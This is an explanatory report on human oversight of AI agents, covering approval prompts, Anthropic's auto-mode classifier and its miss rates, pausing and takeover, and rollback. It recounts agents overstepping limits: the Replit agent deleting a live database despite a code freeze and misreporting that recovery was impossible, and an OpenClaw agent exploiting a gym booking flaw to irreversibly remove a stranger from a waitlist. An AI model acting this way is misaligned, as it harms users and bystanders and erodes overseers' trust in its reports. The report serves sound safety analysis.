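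Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 is weaker evidence. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. But the comparison covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article about satisfied customers on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at Gusto who switches back to approving each action manually when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions contain riskier work and would show more serious harm even if both methods were equally good at preventing it.

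The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it's hard to explain away entirely. Even if real developers were three times as attentive as the testers, they would have missed more than half of the dangerous commands.

### How automated approval works

Anthropic calls its system auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only actions go ahead without review, as do actions the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these permissions, such as the Python rule above. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without review, because the user can inspect them later. The classifier reviews everything else, including most commands and web requests.

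The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it checks the action again, this time with reasoning. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, this second check reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. That low rate may not hold for other systems. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a finding by Serdar and Mertayak that models judging an action hold back authorised work far more often than they allow unsafe work.

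In the design Anthropic describes, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user instead. If no user is available, the run ends.

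This fallback brings a person in at an awkward moment, after a long stretch without prompts and when the agent keeps proposing actions the classifier rejects. Yan's study suggests people may not use the opportunity well. For one group of participants, a model reviewed each action first and referred the doubtful ones to them. It referred all seven actions that went too far, and the participants approved them 46% of the time.

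The classifier also makes mistakes. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it let through 17%. These cases were a harder test than the obviously dangerous commands in the tester study. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate in tests with artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

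A classifier that sees only the command has the same trouble with the Makefile as a person does. Wu and colleagues instead run the command first in an isolated container with no network access, record what it changes, and give a separate model a short report of the effects. If that model rejects the changes, the system restores the container to its earlier state. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8% of cases, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with another company's model as the classifier, so its score is weak evidence about the product Anthropic ships. The method works only for effects that stay inside the container, so it couldn't test, for example, what happens when a payment company receives a fraud flag.

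Automated approval spread quickly in 2026. Anthropic announced it for Claude Code on 24 March as a research preview for one type of subscription (*Auto mode for Claude Code*; announcement reproduced in SQ Magazine). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic said that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for the Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends it well beyond programming. For example, Anthropic's browser extension lets users choose manual or automatic approval for an agent that clicks through websites.

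### Can software know what the user wants?

Wang and colleagues argue that software can't fully automate approval, because only people can supply intent. "Fix this bug" leaves out most of the information needed to decide a borderline case, such as which files matter and how much risk the user accepts, and a more capable model can't recover information that nobody gave it. Malicious instructions that mislead one model may also mislead the model guarding it. Wang and colleagues conclude that models should help people express what they want, but people should still make the final decision.

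They supported this with evidence from 21 products that companies had built. None of the products used what they call intent anchoring, where software checks each action against the user's request. None had adopted approval that adjusts to an action's estimated risk, although they thought Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, came close. They also wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe.

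Auto mode has made these findings partly out of date. Its classifier checks actions against the user's own messages, lets most of them proceed without asking anyone, and is now the default in a major product. The preview came out a few days or weeks before the April survey. Michael and Roesner found more examples in May and June. Codex had an automated reviewer that was off by default. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", still approved the creation of an email draft itself, without telling the user. The figure of 15 out of 21 is still a fair count of the products that could ask for permission in April, but it doesn't show how often they ask now.

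The argument about intent has held up better. When auto mode fails to block a dangerous action, it has typically recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user consented, which is the kind of error Wang and colleagues predicted. Yan's results also support the argument. One of the seven actions that went beyond the task was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the participants asked to approve each action allowed it. Yan counted these approvals as failures to block overreach, but only the participants could know whether they wanted the call, and many may have liked the idea.

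Prompting before every action may not be a good way to find out what people want. Asking them to set general rules in advance didn't work well either. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked only 40% of overreach, the least of the three. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that it's better to ask at the planning stage, while the user is still thinking about the task and the agent hasn't done anything yet. A plan can't cover everything, though, so some actions will still need their own prompt.

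### Choosing which actions need a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible basic arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest, sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. When an agent makes decisions about other people, it also matters who a mistake would harm and whether the person asked to approve the action could spot it.

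An agent rarely needs to ask permission for an action whose effects the operator can fully undo. Whether the effects can be undone may depend on someone else. The operator can't fully undo the effects of the fraud flag, for example, once the payment company has acted on it. The permission prompt should say when effects can't be undone, because people can't be expected to work this out from the name of a command.

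Permission rules have to account for the combined stakes of an agent's actions. If the agent may pay refunds of up to €200 without asking, a fault that wrongly pays 500 of them could cost €100,000 without any single payment exceeding the limit. A daily limit on total refunds would stop this, though it is a crude solution. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

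Actions that affect other people deserve more caution than actions that affect the user, because the user will probably notice a problem such as a missing file and object. Some of Anthropic's customers have reached this conclusion. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health who stopped auto mode from approving emails and chat messages to other people, and an engineer at Nuro who uses it for all his own code but checks its reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

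An approval prompt is useful only if it shows enough for the person to judge the action. Otherwise, approval just delays the action and records who approved it. The organisation should then improve the prompt or stop the agent from taking that action.

Applied to the refund case, these rules give the following division:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake? | Who decides? |
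|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order, policy and parcel weight | Nothing to undo | Nobody directly | Agent |
| Pay a €140 refund | Only by charging the customer again | Retailer | Agent, within a limit per refund and per day |
| Refuse a refund on suspicion of fraud | Yes, by paying late | Customer | Team lead |
| Set the shared fraud flag | Not once the payment company has acted on it | Customer | Team lead |
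| Close the account | Yes, but she is locked out in the meantime | Customer | Team lead |
| Email the customer about the outcome | No | Customer | Agent, after the team lead has decided |

The refusal, the flag and the closure all rest on the same weight comparison, so one prompt should cover all three. It should show that the customer would lose €140 and her account, and that the payment company would see her listed as a suspected fraudster. Below that, it should show the parcel's weight (1.7 kg), the item she was returning (boots, listed at 1.6 kg) and the item she kept (a coat). The retailer's software would have to fetch the boots' weight itself, since the agent never opened the product page. The team lead should be able to approve some or all of the three actions, ask the customer for her postal receipt, or reject the suspicion and pay.

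This division also keeps the number of prompts manageable. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 returns a day and makes four changes for each. If the team lead had to approve every change, she would need about 37 hours a day, assuming each approval took 33 seconds, as it did with Hossain and colleagues' best design. With this division, if the agent suspects fraud in 2% of returns, she gets 20 prompts a day and needs 11 minutes. Even at five minutes per prompt, she would finish in under two hours.

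The retailer shouldn't hand these 20 prompts to a classifier like Anthropic's, however well it did against the testers. That classifier flags actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised, and setting a fraud flag is part of what the retailer told its agent to do. A classifier that receives the instruction and the command, but not the scale readings, can't detect that the agent compared one pair of boots with a whole order. The team lead could notice, but even 20 prompts a day may become routine if nearly all of them are right. The retailer would have to insert known errors occasionally to check whether she is still reading.

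## Interrupting, redirecting and taking over a running agent

An approval prompt covers one action, before it happens. Once an agent is working, a person can also pause it, stop it permanently, send it a new instruction or do part of the job by hand. The agent can also pause to ask a question. Each of these can leave work half done, and whoever continues it needs to know the state of the work.

### What a pause has to hold

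An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Pausing the loop prevents the next action but can't recall a request already sent. Suppose the retailer's agent runs slowly enough for the team lead to pause it while it is setting the fraud flag. The flag may still go through a second later. The software should wait for the database to reply and then show her the current state: the refund has been refused, the flag is set, the account is open, and the email has not been sent.

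If the connection drops before a reply arrives, the screen should show the status as unknown. A person who reads "failed" will probably try again, and repeating a refund can pay the customer twice. Programmers prevent this by attaching a unique number to each request so that the receiving system ignores duplicates, but an agent that clicks through someone else's website usually can't attach one. When OpenAI launched a remote browser for ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warned that the final screenshot could appear blank even though the task had succeeded, and told users to check the result before retrying.

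The agent may also have handed work to other software, such as an email due to go out in ten minutes. Many agents start sub-agents, separate agents that each handle part of the task. If the retailer's agent had given the account closure to a sub-agent, and the pause reached only the main agent, the sub-agent could close the customer's account even though the team lead's screen showed the agent as paused.

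The table sets out what each kind of intervention requires.

| Control | Step in progress | Queued actions and sub-agents | What someone must know before work continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Let it finish, or mark its result unknown | Hold them all | What is done, what is waiting, and what has changed outside since the pause |
| Stop | The same | Cancel them all and withdraw the agent's access | Which changes took effect, so that a new run doesn't repeat them |
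| Redirect by message | Let it finish, unless the person also pauses | Cancel whatever the new instruction contradicts, and pass the instruction on | How the agent's plan has changed |
| Take over by hand | Let it finish before the person gets control | Hold them, so that person and agent don't act at once | What the person changed; the agent must look again before acting |
| Agent stops to ask | Ask before starting it | Hold whatever depends on the answer | What the agent found, the options, and what happens if nobody replies |

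Agents that work in the background make the third column harder to satisfy. Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, keep working between conversations, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can redirect a dot as it works and pause it at any time. The activity list described in TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* separates work in progress from scheduled and completed work, which a user needs to see before pausing a dot. Stopping a dot completely is harder. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, disconnecting an app ends new access but leaves any data the dot has already saved from it. Resetting the dot clears its memories and scheduled tasks, but also deletes the conversations that might explain what it had been doing.

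### Redirecting an agent and taking its place

In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* said that users could interrupt the agent at any point with new instructions and it would continue without losing its progress. Developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed that summer had less success with their coding agents. One found that an agent still didn't get back on track after being given the right information partway through, so the developer stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

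This is probably because the mistaken steps stay in the text the model reads before each new action. If the team lead told the retailer's agent that the customer had kept the coat, the agent's log would still contain the conclusion that the parcel was half empty. Restarting removes the mistaken steps, but the new run may have no record of what the old one did. A programmer can find out by looking at the files. For refunds and emails, someone has to give the new run a list of those already sent.

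When a person takes over by hand, the agent has no record of what they did. ChatGPT agent had a "Take over browser" command for steps such as logging in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that the system captured no screenshots while the user was in control, which protected passwords but also hid from the agent any other changes the user made. The agent then tried to continue from its earlier state, and sometimes couldn't.

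OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent in favour of ChatGPT Work. At launch, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser ended the task if a website required a login. It now pauses and shows a secure form that sends the password to the remote browser without revealing it to the model. According to the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks the user to take over when it gets stuck, and a user who wants control sooner can ask for a link. This suits an agent that needs help with a puzzle, but it is a slow way to stop one that is about to make a mistake, because the user has to request control from the agent and then open the link.

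Takeover can also fail when someone needs it. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes testing the new login feature the day after its release in August 2026. On a Mac, the agent sometimes asked for a manual takeover when the interface was frozen or the login panel hadn't appeared. On an iPhone, the reviewer was able to take over and solve a CAPTCHA, a test designed to block bots.

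### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on how often people interrupt a running agent. It covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions on full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

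Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though it also suits a company that sells agents and advises governments against requiring approval for every action. But the figures could look the same even if nobody had become better at supervising. A user who rejects an action at a prompt has no need to interrupt it, so without prompts the same objections are recorded as interruptions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. All the accounts in the data opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

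In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% and reacted to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. In 7% they had all the help they needed, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for these reasons in the same proportions, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

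A count of interruptions also doesn't show how many errors went uninterrupted. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions can become rarer because the agent has improved, or more common because the user has stopped answering prompts. To show better supervision, Anthropic would have to measure what share of harmful actions each group stops in time.

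For now, the evidence supports only a change in the style of oversight. That change may do little harm, since people caught few dangerous commands at approval prompts in Anthropic's later tester study. Programmers can also test code before releasing it, so they can correct mistakes late more easily than a retailer whose agent has already emailed the customer. Since automated approval became the default in August, new users start with few prompts and have to learn when to interrupt without first watching the agent one action at a time.

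### What developers do instead of watching

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews suggest that little live watching goes on. They identified four kinds of oversight work:

- **Control in advance:** setting limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- **Planning together:** drafting the approach with the agent, splitting the job into small pieces, and sometimes writing the crucial bit of code for it.
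- **Monitoring in real time:** following the agent's actions and stepping in.
- **Review afterwards:** checking and correcting the result.

Most of the discussion was about reviewing the agent's work after it had finished. The developers rarely monitored in real time, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a run taking too long. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent starts doing things he hadn't asked for. Because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, most could wait for the result.

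They then had more code than they could read, and after each correction they had to reread it in case the agent had changed something else. So they took shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work, although coding agents often abandon planned steps. Others relied on passing tests, and one of them argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Others skimmed the code for anything odd.

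Another shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". A second developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two models can easily share a mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything. Skimming a prototype does little harm, but trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is harder to defend, because the developer checks less carefully where errors are hardest to recognise.

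The researchers and most of the developers worked at Microsoft, though developers at other firms described similar experiences. The interviews date from July and August 2025. In Anthropic's data, the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. Waiting for the result is riskier when a run lasts that long.

### What people miss when they do watch

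Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how people supervise an AI agent on websites built to manipulate visitors. They made 16 mock sites, each with one trick, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight done by Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time. To avoid delays, participants watched recordings of Operator's runs. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement, but they couldn't message the agent or take over.

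People avoided more of the tricks when supervising. Tang and colleagues count 14 of the 16 as improvements, but on four of those, everyone avoided the trick whether or not they were supervising. Supervising people therefore did better on ten tricks, the same on four and worse on two. Each figure is based on about 11 people.

Much of the credit belongs to Operator. When the researchers tested it on its own, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are the better test of what the supervisor adds. The published percentages imply these counts:

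| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option already selected | 4 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Confusingly worded consent question | 5 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Pressure to disclose information | 3 of 12 | 5 of 10 |
| Important terms disguised | 2 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 4 of 10 | 3 of 12 |
| All five | 18 of 55 | 29 of 55 |

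Supervision helped, but people still fell for the trick in nearly half of the cases that most needed their judgement. Many of the successes came from participants ending the task, often because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and not because they had spotted the trick. Ending a task had no consequences for them in the study, but a team lead who abandoned every odd-looking run would soon have a queue of unfinished returns.

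Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two, often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice, which took their attention away from the website.

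Tang and colleagues suggest showing the agent's reasons and actions on the web page itself, so that people have only one place to look. They also suggest letting either the person or the agent start a handover, because a distracted supervisor will miss the moment to step in and an agent that asks about everything will wear people out.

### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code already stops to ask more often than its users interrupt it, according to Anthropic, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for passwords or access in 12%, and to request approval before acting in only 11%. Offering a choice is close to what Tang and colleagues' participants wanted. One asked for the top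 three options so that he could decide before the agent went ahead.

Anthropic warns that Claude may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moment. An agent can also fail to ask because it sees nothing to ask about, as when the retailer's agent had no doubts about the parcel's weight. In Tang and colleagues' tests, two of the models noticed that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked and left it ticked, and one saw a duplicate item in the cart and checked out anyway. Those models date from 2025, but the problem is likely to persist wherever an agent decides what to mention.

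Fixed rules about when to pause are helpful because they apply whether or not the agent has doubts. ChatGPT Work's browser is supposed to request confirmation before any booking or payment. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a browser agent that pauses on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that Dots come with built-in rules about when to ask, and that users can add their own.

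An agent that asks a question also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of agents, records that ChatGPT agent could in some cases go ahead if the user didn't respond. Going ahead is reasonable when choosing a chart colour but unacceptable when setting a fraud flag. If nobody answers the retailer's agent, it should leave the refund pending and the flag unset, then pass the case to someone else after a few hours.

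### When a hired worker takes over

Some companies hand the agent's work to a person they employ instead of to the user. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can phone US businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote, and then give the user a transcript and summary. Some businesses won't talk to it. Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse’s phone calls?*, citing internal posts seen by Reuters, reports that one Meta employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI. Meta then enabled a "human concierge" for half of its employees, in which contractors place some of the calls.

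When Meta tested using human callers for its AI agent, Muse, employees objected that strangers in a call centre might hear private information. The Business Times' *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* reports that one employee learned from a transcript that a contractor had made a racist reference while negotiating the employee's internet bill. A Meta vice-president conceded that starting without proper disclosure "was a miss" and said the company had "rolled back this feature" for now. She also said that human callers had reached success rates of 95% to 98% in some tests, higher than the AI's. The test was internal, and Gulf News' *Meta tests humans to handle some calls* cautions against mistaking it for a hidden part of Muse's public service.

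Google's phone agent Duplex relied on people in a similar way. According to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, about a quarter of its calls in 2019 began with a human caller, and 15% of those begun by the AI needed one later. A person therefore took part in roughly 36% of calls. The AI search company Perplexity also had people check some of its shopping agent's purchases.

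A hired worker may be able to finish a task that the agent can't, but knows less than the user about what the user wants. Someone negotiating an internet bill needs to know the highest price the user will accept and whether a longer contract is allowed, but doesn't need the rest of the user's messages. The user should know before the call that a person may make it, and be able to refuse. The transcript should mark who was speaking when. Otherwise, if the user complains, neither the user nor Meta can tell whether the model or the contractor was at fault.

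## Reversing what an agent has already done

A person who takes over from an agent, or finds its mistake the next morning, has to deal with the changes the agent has already made. What the retailer can repair depends partly on the action and partly on what the retailer set up beforehand.

### What makes an action reversible

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them.

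- **Reversible:** undoing the action leaves nothing behind. An agent that ticks a box on an unsubmitted form can untick it.
- **Compensatable:** the effect persists, but a second action can counterbalance it. If an agent announces a meeting by mistake, it can send a cancellation.
- **Irreversible:** nothing restores the earlier state. Yang and colleagues give the examples of deleting an account's archives and completing a financial settlement.

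*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action a as reversible if some action a⁻¹ exists such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id, which means that doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. It also counts an action as irreversible when a compensating action exists but costs too much, so whether an action is reversible can depend on the operator's budget.

Whether an agent's action can be reversed can depend on backups, timing and permissions. A deleted database can be restored only if somebody kept a copy. An email can be cancelled while it is still in the outbox. An agent may be allowed to cancel a booking but not to make it again. A fixed list of "safe" and "dangerous" commands will therefore get some cases wrong.

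### Snapshots and checkpoints

A snapshot is a stored copy of files or a database at one moment. A checkpoint is a saved point in an agent's run. Rollback means restoring a system to its state before the agent acted.

Reversing an agent's actions involves restoring both its context, which is the text it works from, and the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only in part. If the operator restores the files but not the context, the agent continues from a log of edits that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and gives the agent information from the failed attempt. Without that information, the retailer's agent would probably repeat its comparison of 1.7 kg with 3.2 kg.

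Restoring a snapshot also discards every change made after it was taken. If the retailer discovered the refund error three days later and restored its whole customer database, it would erase three days of other customers' orders. Copying back only this customer's entries avoids that, but the retailer then needs a decision record that lists every entry the agent changed.

A rollback can cause a new error. Suppose the agent pays a refund, the run crashes, and the software restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The restored context doesn't include the payment, so the agent pays again. Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a prototype called ACRFence that guards against both errors by keeping a separate log of irreversible effects and checking it at every restore. It works only for effects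 that someone has identified as irreversible.

### Changes that wait before taking effect

Software can also hold a change in a queue until a person releases it or a set time passes. Until then, the change is easy to undo because it has not affected anything outside the queue.

IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a cleaning company whose agent reads job-completion forms and decides whether to update an existing record or add a new one. A wrong choice could overwrite a good record and affect what people get paid. CJ Combs, the consultant on the project, added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary buffer. The system notifies an employee, who can undo the change if the agent finds signs of duplication or overwriting. The safeguard still relies on an agent to notice the problem.

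Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC prefers to let an agent coordinate the work but leave the critical step, updating the database, to a fixed script. The script also writes an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact reverse operation. Because the script does the same thing every time, its undo file is more reliable than an agent's account of what it changed.

### Compensating actions in reverse order

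When a job spans several systems, no single snapshot covers it. Database designers have dealt with this since 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a long job split into steps that each have a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

The order in which an agent undoes its steps matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. An agent organising a workshop might book a room, order lunch for that room and invite the guests. To call off the workshop, the agent should cancel the invitations, then the lunch, then the room. If it cancelled the room first and then crashed, the lunch would still be delivered to a room it no longer had.

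*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this to agents. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions while planning the job. In STRATUS, a separate undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses a batch if a severity score shows that the batch made matters worse. *POLAR* objects that neither system sets out the recovery path for inspection in advance, so people can audit a rollback only after it has run and may not discover until then that a compensating action doesn't work.

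Compensation is harder when several agents share the same data. If one agent closes a customer's account and another then cancels her open orders because the account is closed, reopening the account won't bring back the orders. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem. It requires explicit authorisation before any action that can't be compensated for.

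Yang and colleagues built a prototype, TaskVM, that shows users these distinctions. Before a rollback, a dialog previews the steps that the software would restore and marks the effects that it can't reverse automatically. After an action, a second instance of the agent's model checks fresh screenshots without seeing the agent's reasoning, though Yang and colleagues warn that both instances can still make the same mistake. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials, while two ordinary agents did so in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5. But the ordinary agents had no restore command, and with only six trials, TaskVM's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

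Yang and colleagues also had 37 people use TaskVM and a chat interface with replayed runs, so the outcomes were identical. People felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more. This is encouraging for the dialog's design, but the study measured only how people felt about recovery. Their extra confidence could do harm if a third of real rollbacks failed.

### The Replit database

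The best-known rollback of an agent's mistake nearly didn't happen because the agent reported that a rollback was impossible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

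Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and had repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The warnings were only text for the model to read, and the software did not enforce them. Lemkin also hadn't realised that his development version and the live app shared one database. The agent's explanation, that it "panicked" when its queries came back empty, is weak evidence of the cause.

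When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on X, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the company's checkpoints had made the recovery possible and that the agent had hallucinated its answer. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

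Trusting the agent's account could have made the loss permanent in practice. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation at the time, which warned that a rollback also removed later edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent. If Lemkin had spent a week rebuilding the records by hand, a rollback would have erased that work. It would also have removed the conversation that showed what went wrong, which is a good reason to save a copy of the log before restoring anything.

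Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within days:

- Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically.
- It extended its checkpoints and added one-click restore.
- It made the agent search the company's documentation, so that it would give accurate answers about recovery.
- It started work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it.

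NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that users still couldn't enforce a code freeze. Planning mode lets users avoid code changes by not asking for any, but it doesn't lock the code.

Separating the development database from the live one probably matters most, because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction and nobody notices. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses a separate one. Better answers from the agent about recovery would also help, but a person in Lemkin's position shouldn't have to ask it. The platform can list the existing restore points on a page that the agent doesn't write. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim.

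### A commercial rewind button

In August 2025, a month after the Replit incident, the data-security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature for agents. IT Brew reports that the feature takes snapshots of the systems a customer already monitors with Rubrik's Agent Cloud and can roll back an agent's unwanted changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories.

Devvret Rishi, Rubrik's general manager of AI, said that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo, as are actions "outside of your four walls of control". Rubrik would also have no snapshot of a system that the customer hasn't connected to Agent Cloud.

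In the refund case, a product like this could restore the retailer's own entries for the refund, the flag and the account. A snapshot of the retailer's systems cannot reverse the email or whatever the payment company did with the flag, because both are outside those systems, and these are the two effects the retailer most needs help with.

### The gym waiting list

An agent can also do something irreversible to a person its user has never met. On 10 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that Andrew Bird of Melbourne had asked an agent to book him into a popular gym class. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

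The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the agent's messages from the ABC report. The agent wrote that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It said it had tested this on the person in first place on the waitlist, and that Bird was now third. When Bird told it to undo the change, it replied, "Bad news. I can't add them back."

The reason was that the gym's software let users make reservations or join waiting lists only for themselves, but didn't apply the same check to cancellations. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the queue but couldn't put them back. Rejoining wouldn't have fully repaired the harm either, because the stranger would have started at the end of the queue.

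Bird had the agent email the software provider to disclose the flaw. The agent had the stranger's user ID, so the email could also have asked the provider to restore that person's place, but the reports don't mention such a request. According to The Next Web, nobody appears to have contacted the stranger. Unlike Bird, who saw the whole exchange, the stranger had no way to connect the lost place with an agent.

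The evidence for this incident is thin. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, dates it to April and attributes the story to Bird's own account. Bird declined to speak to the BBC and has deleted his blog post about the incident. The booking company wouldn't discuss specific security matters. Reports disagree about the order of events. The Next Web reports that the agent cancelled the stranger's place before Bird asked about the list, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it did so in response to his request. AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page sensibly qualifies its account with "reportedly".

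If the account is accurate, requiring the agent to identify a working way to undo a change before making it would have prevented the change. So would a simpler rule that the agent may change only its user's own bookings. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), advised people to have a human review an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users of a service. It also told organisations to check their own software for such flaws, the only one of these measures that would have protected the stranger from every agent.

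### How often a way back exists

Published descriptions of AI agents rarely explain how to repair the effects of an agent's actions. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear means of recovery in only two of 63 artefacts, both research papers. None of the 17 sources of other kinds, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, qualified. To count, an artefact had to describe a way to undo, compensate for, pause or otherwise repair an external effect, in enough detail for a reader to recognise what that method did. Merely retrying the same task didn't count.

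Recovery was coded as partial in 38 artefacts, unclear in 20, explicitly missing in 2 and not applicable in 1. Most of these works therefore mention something like a snapshot or a handoff but don't specify which effects it can undo. An operator choosing a product may have little other information about recovery.

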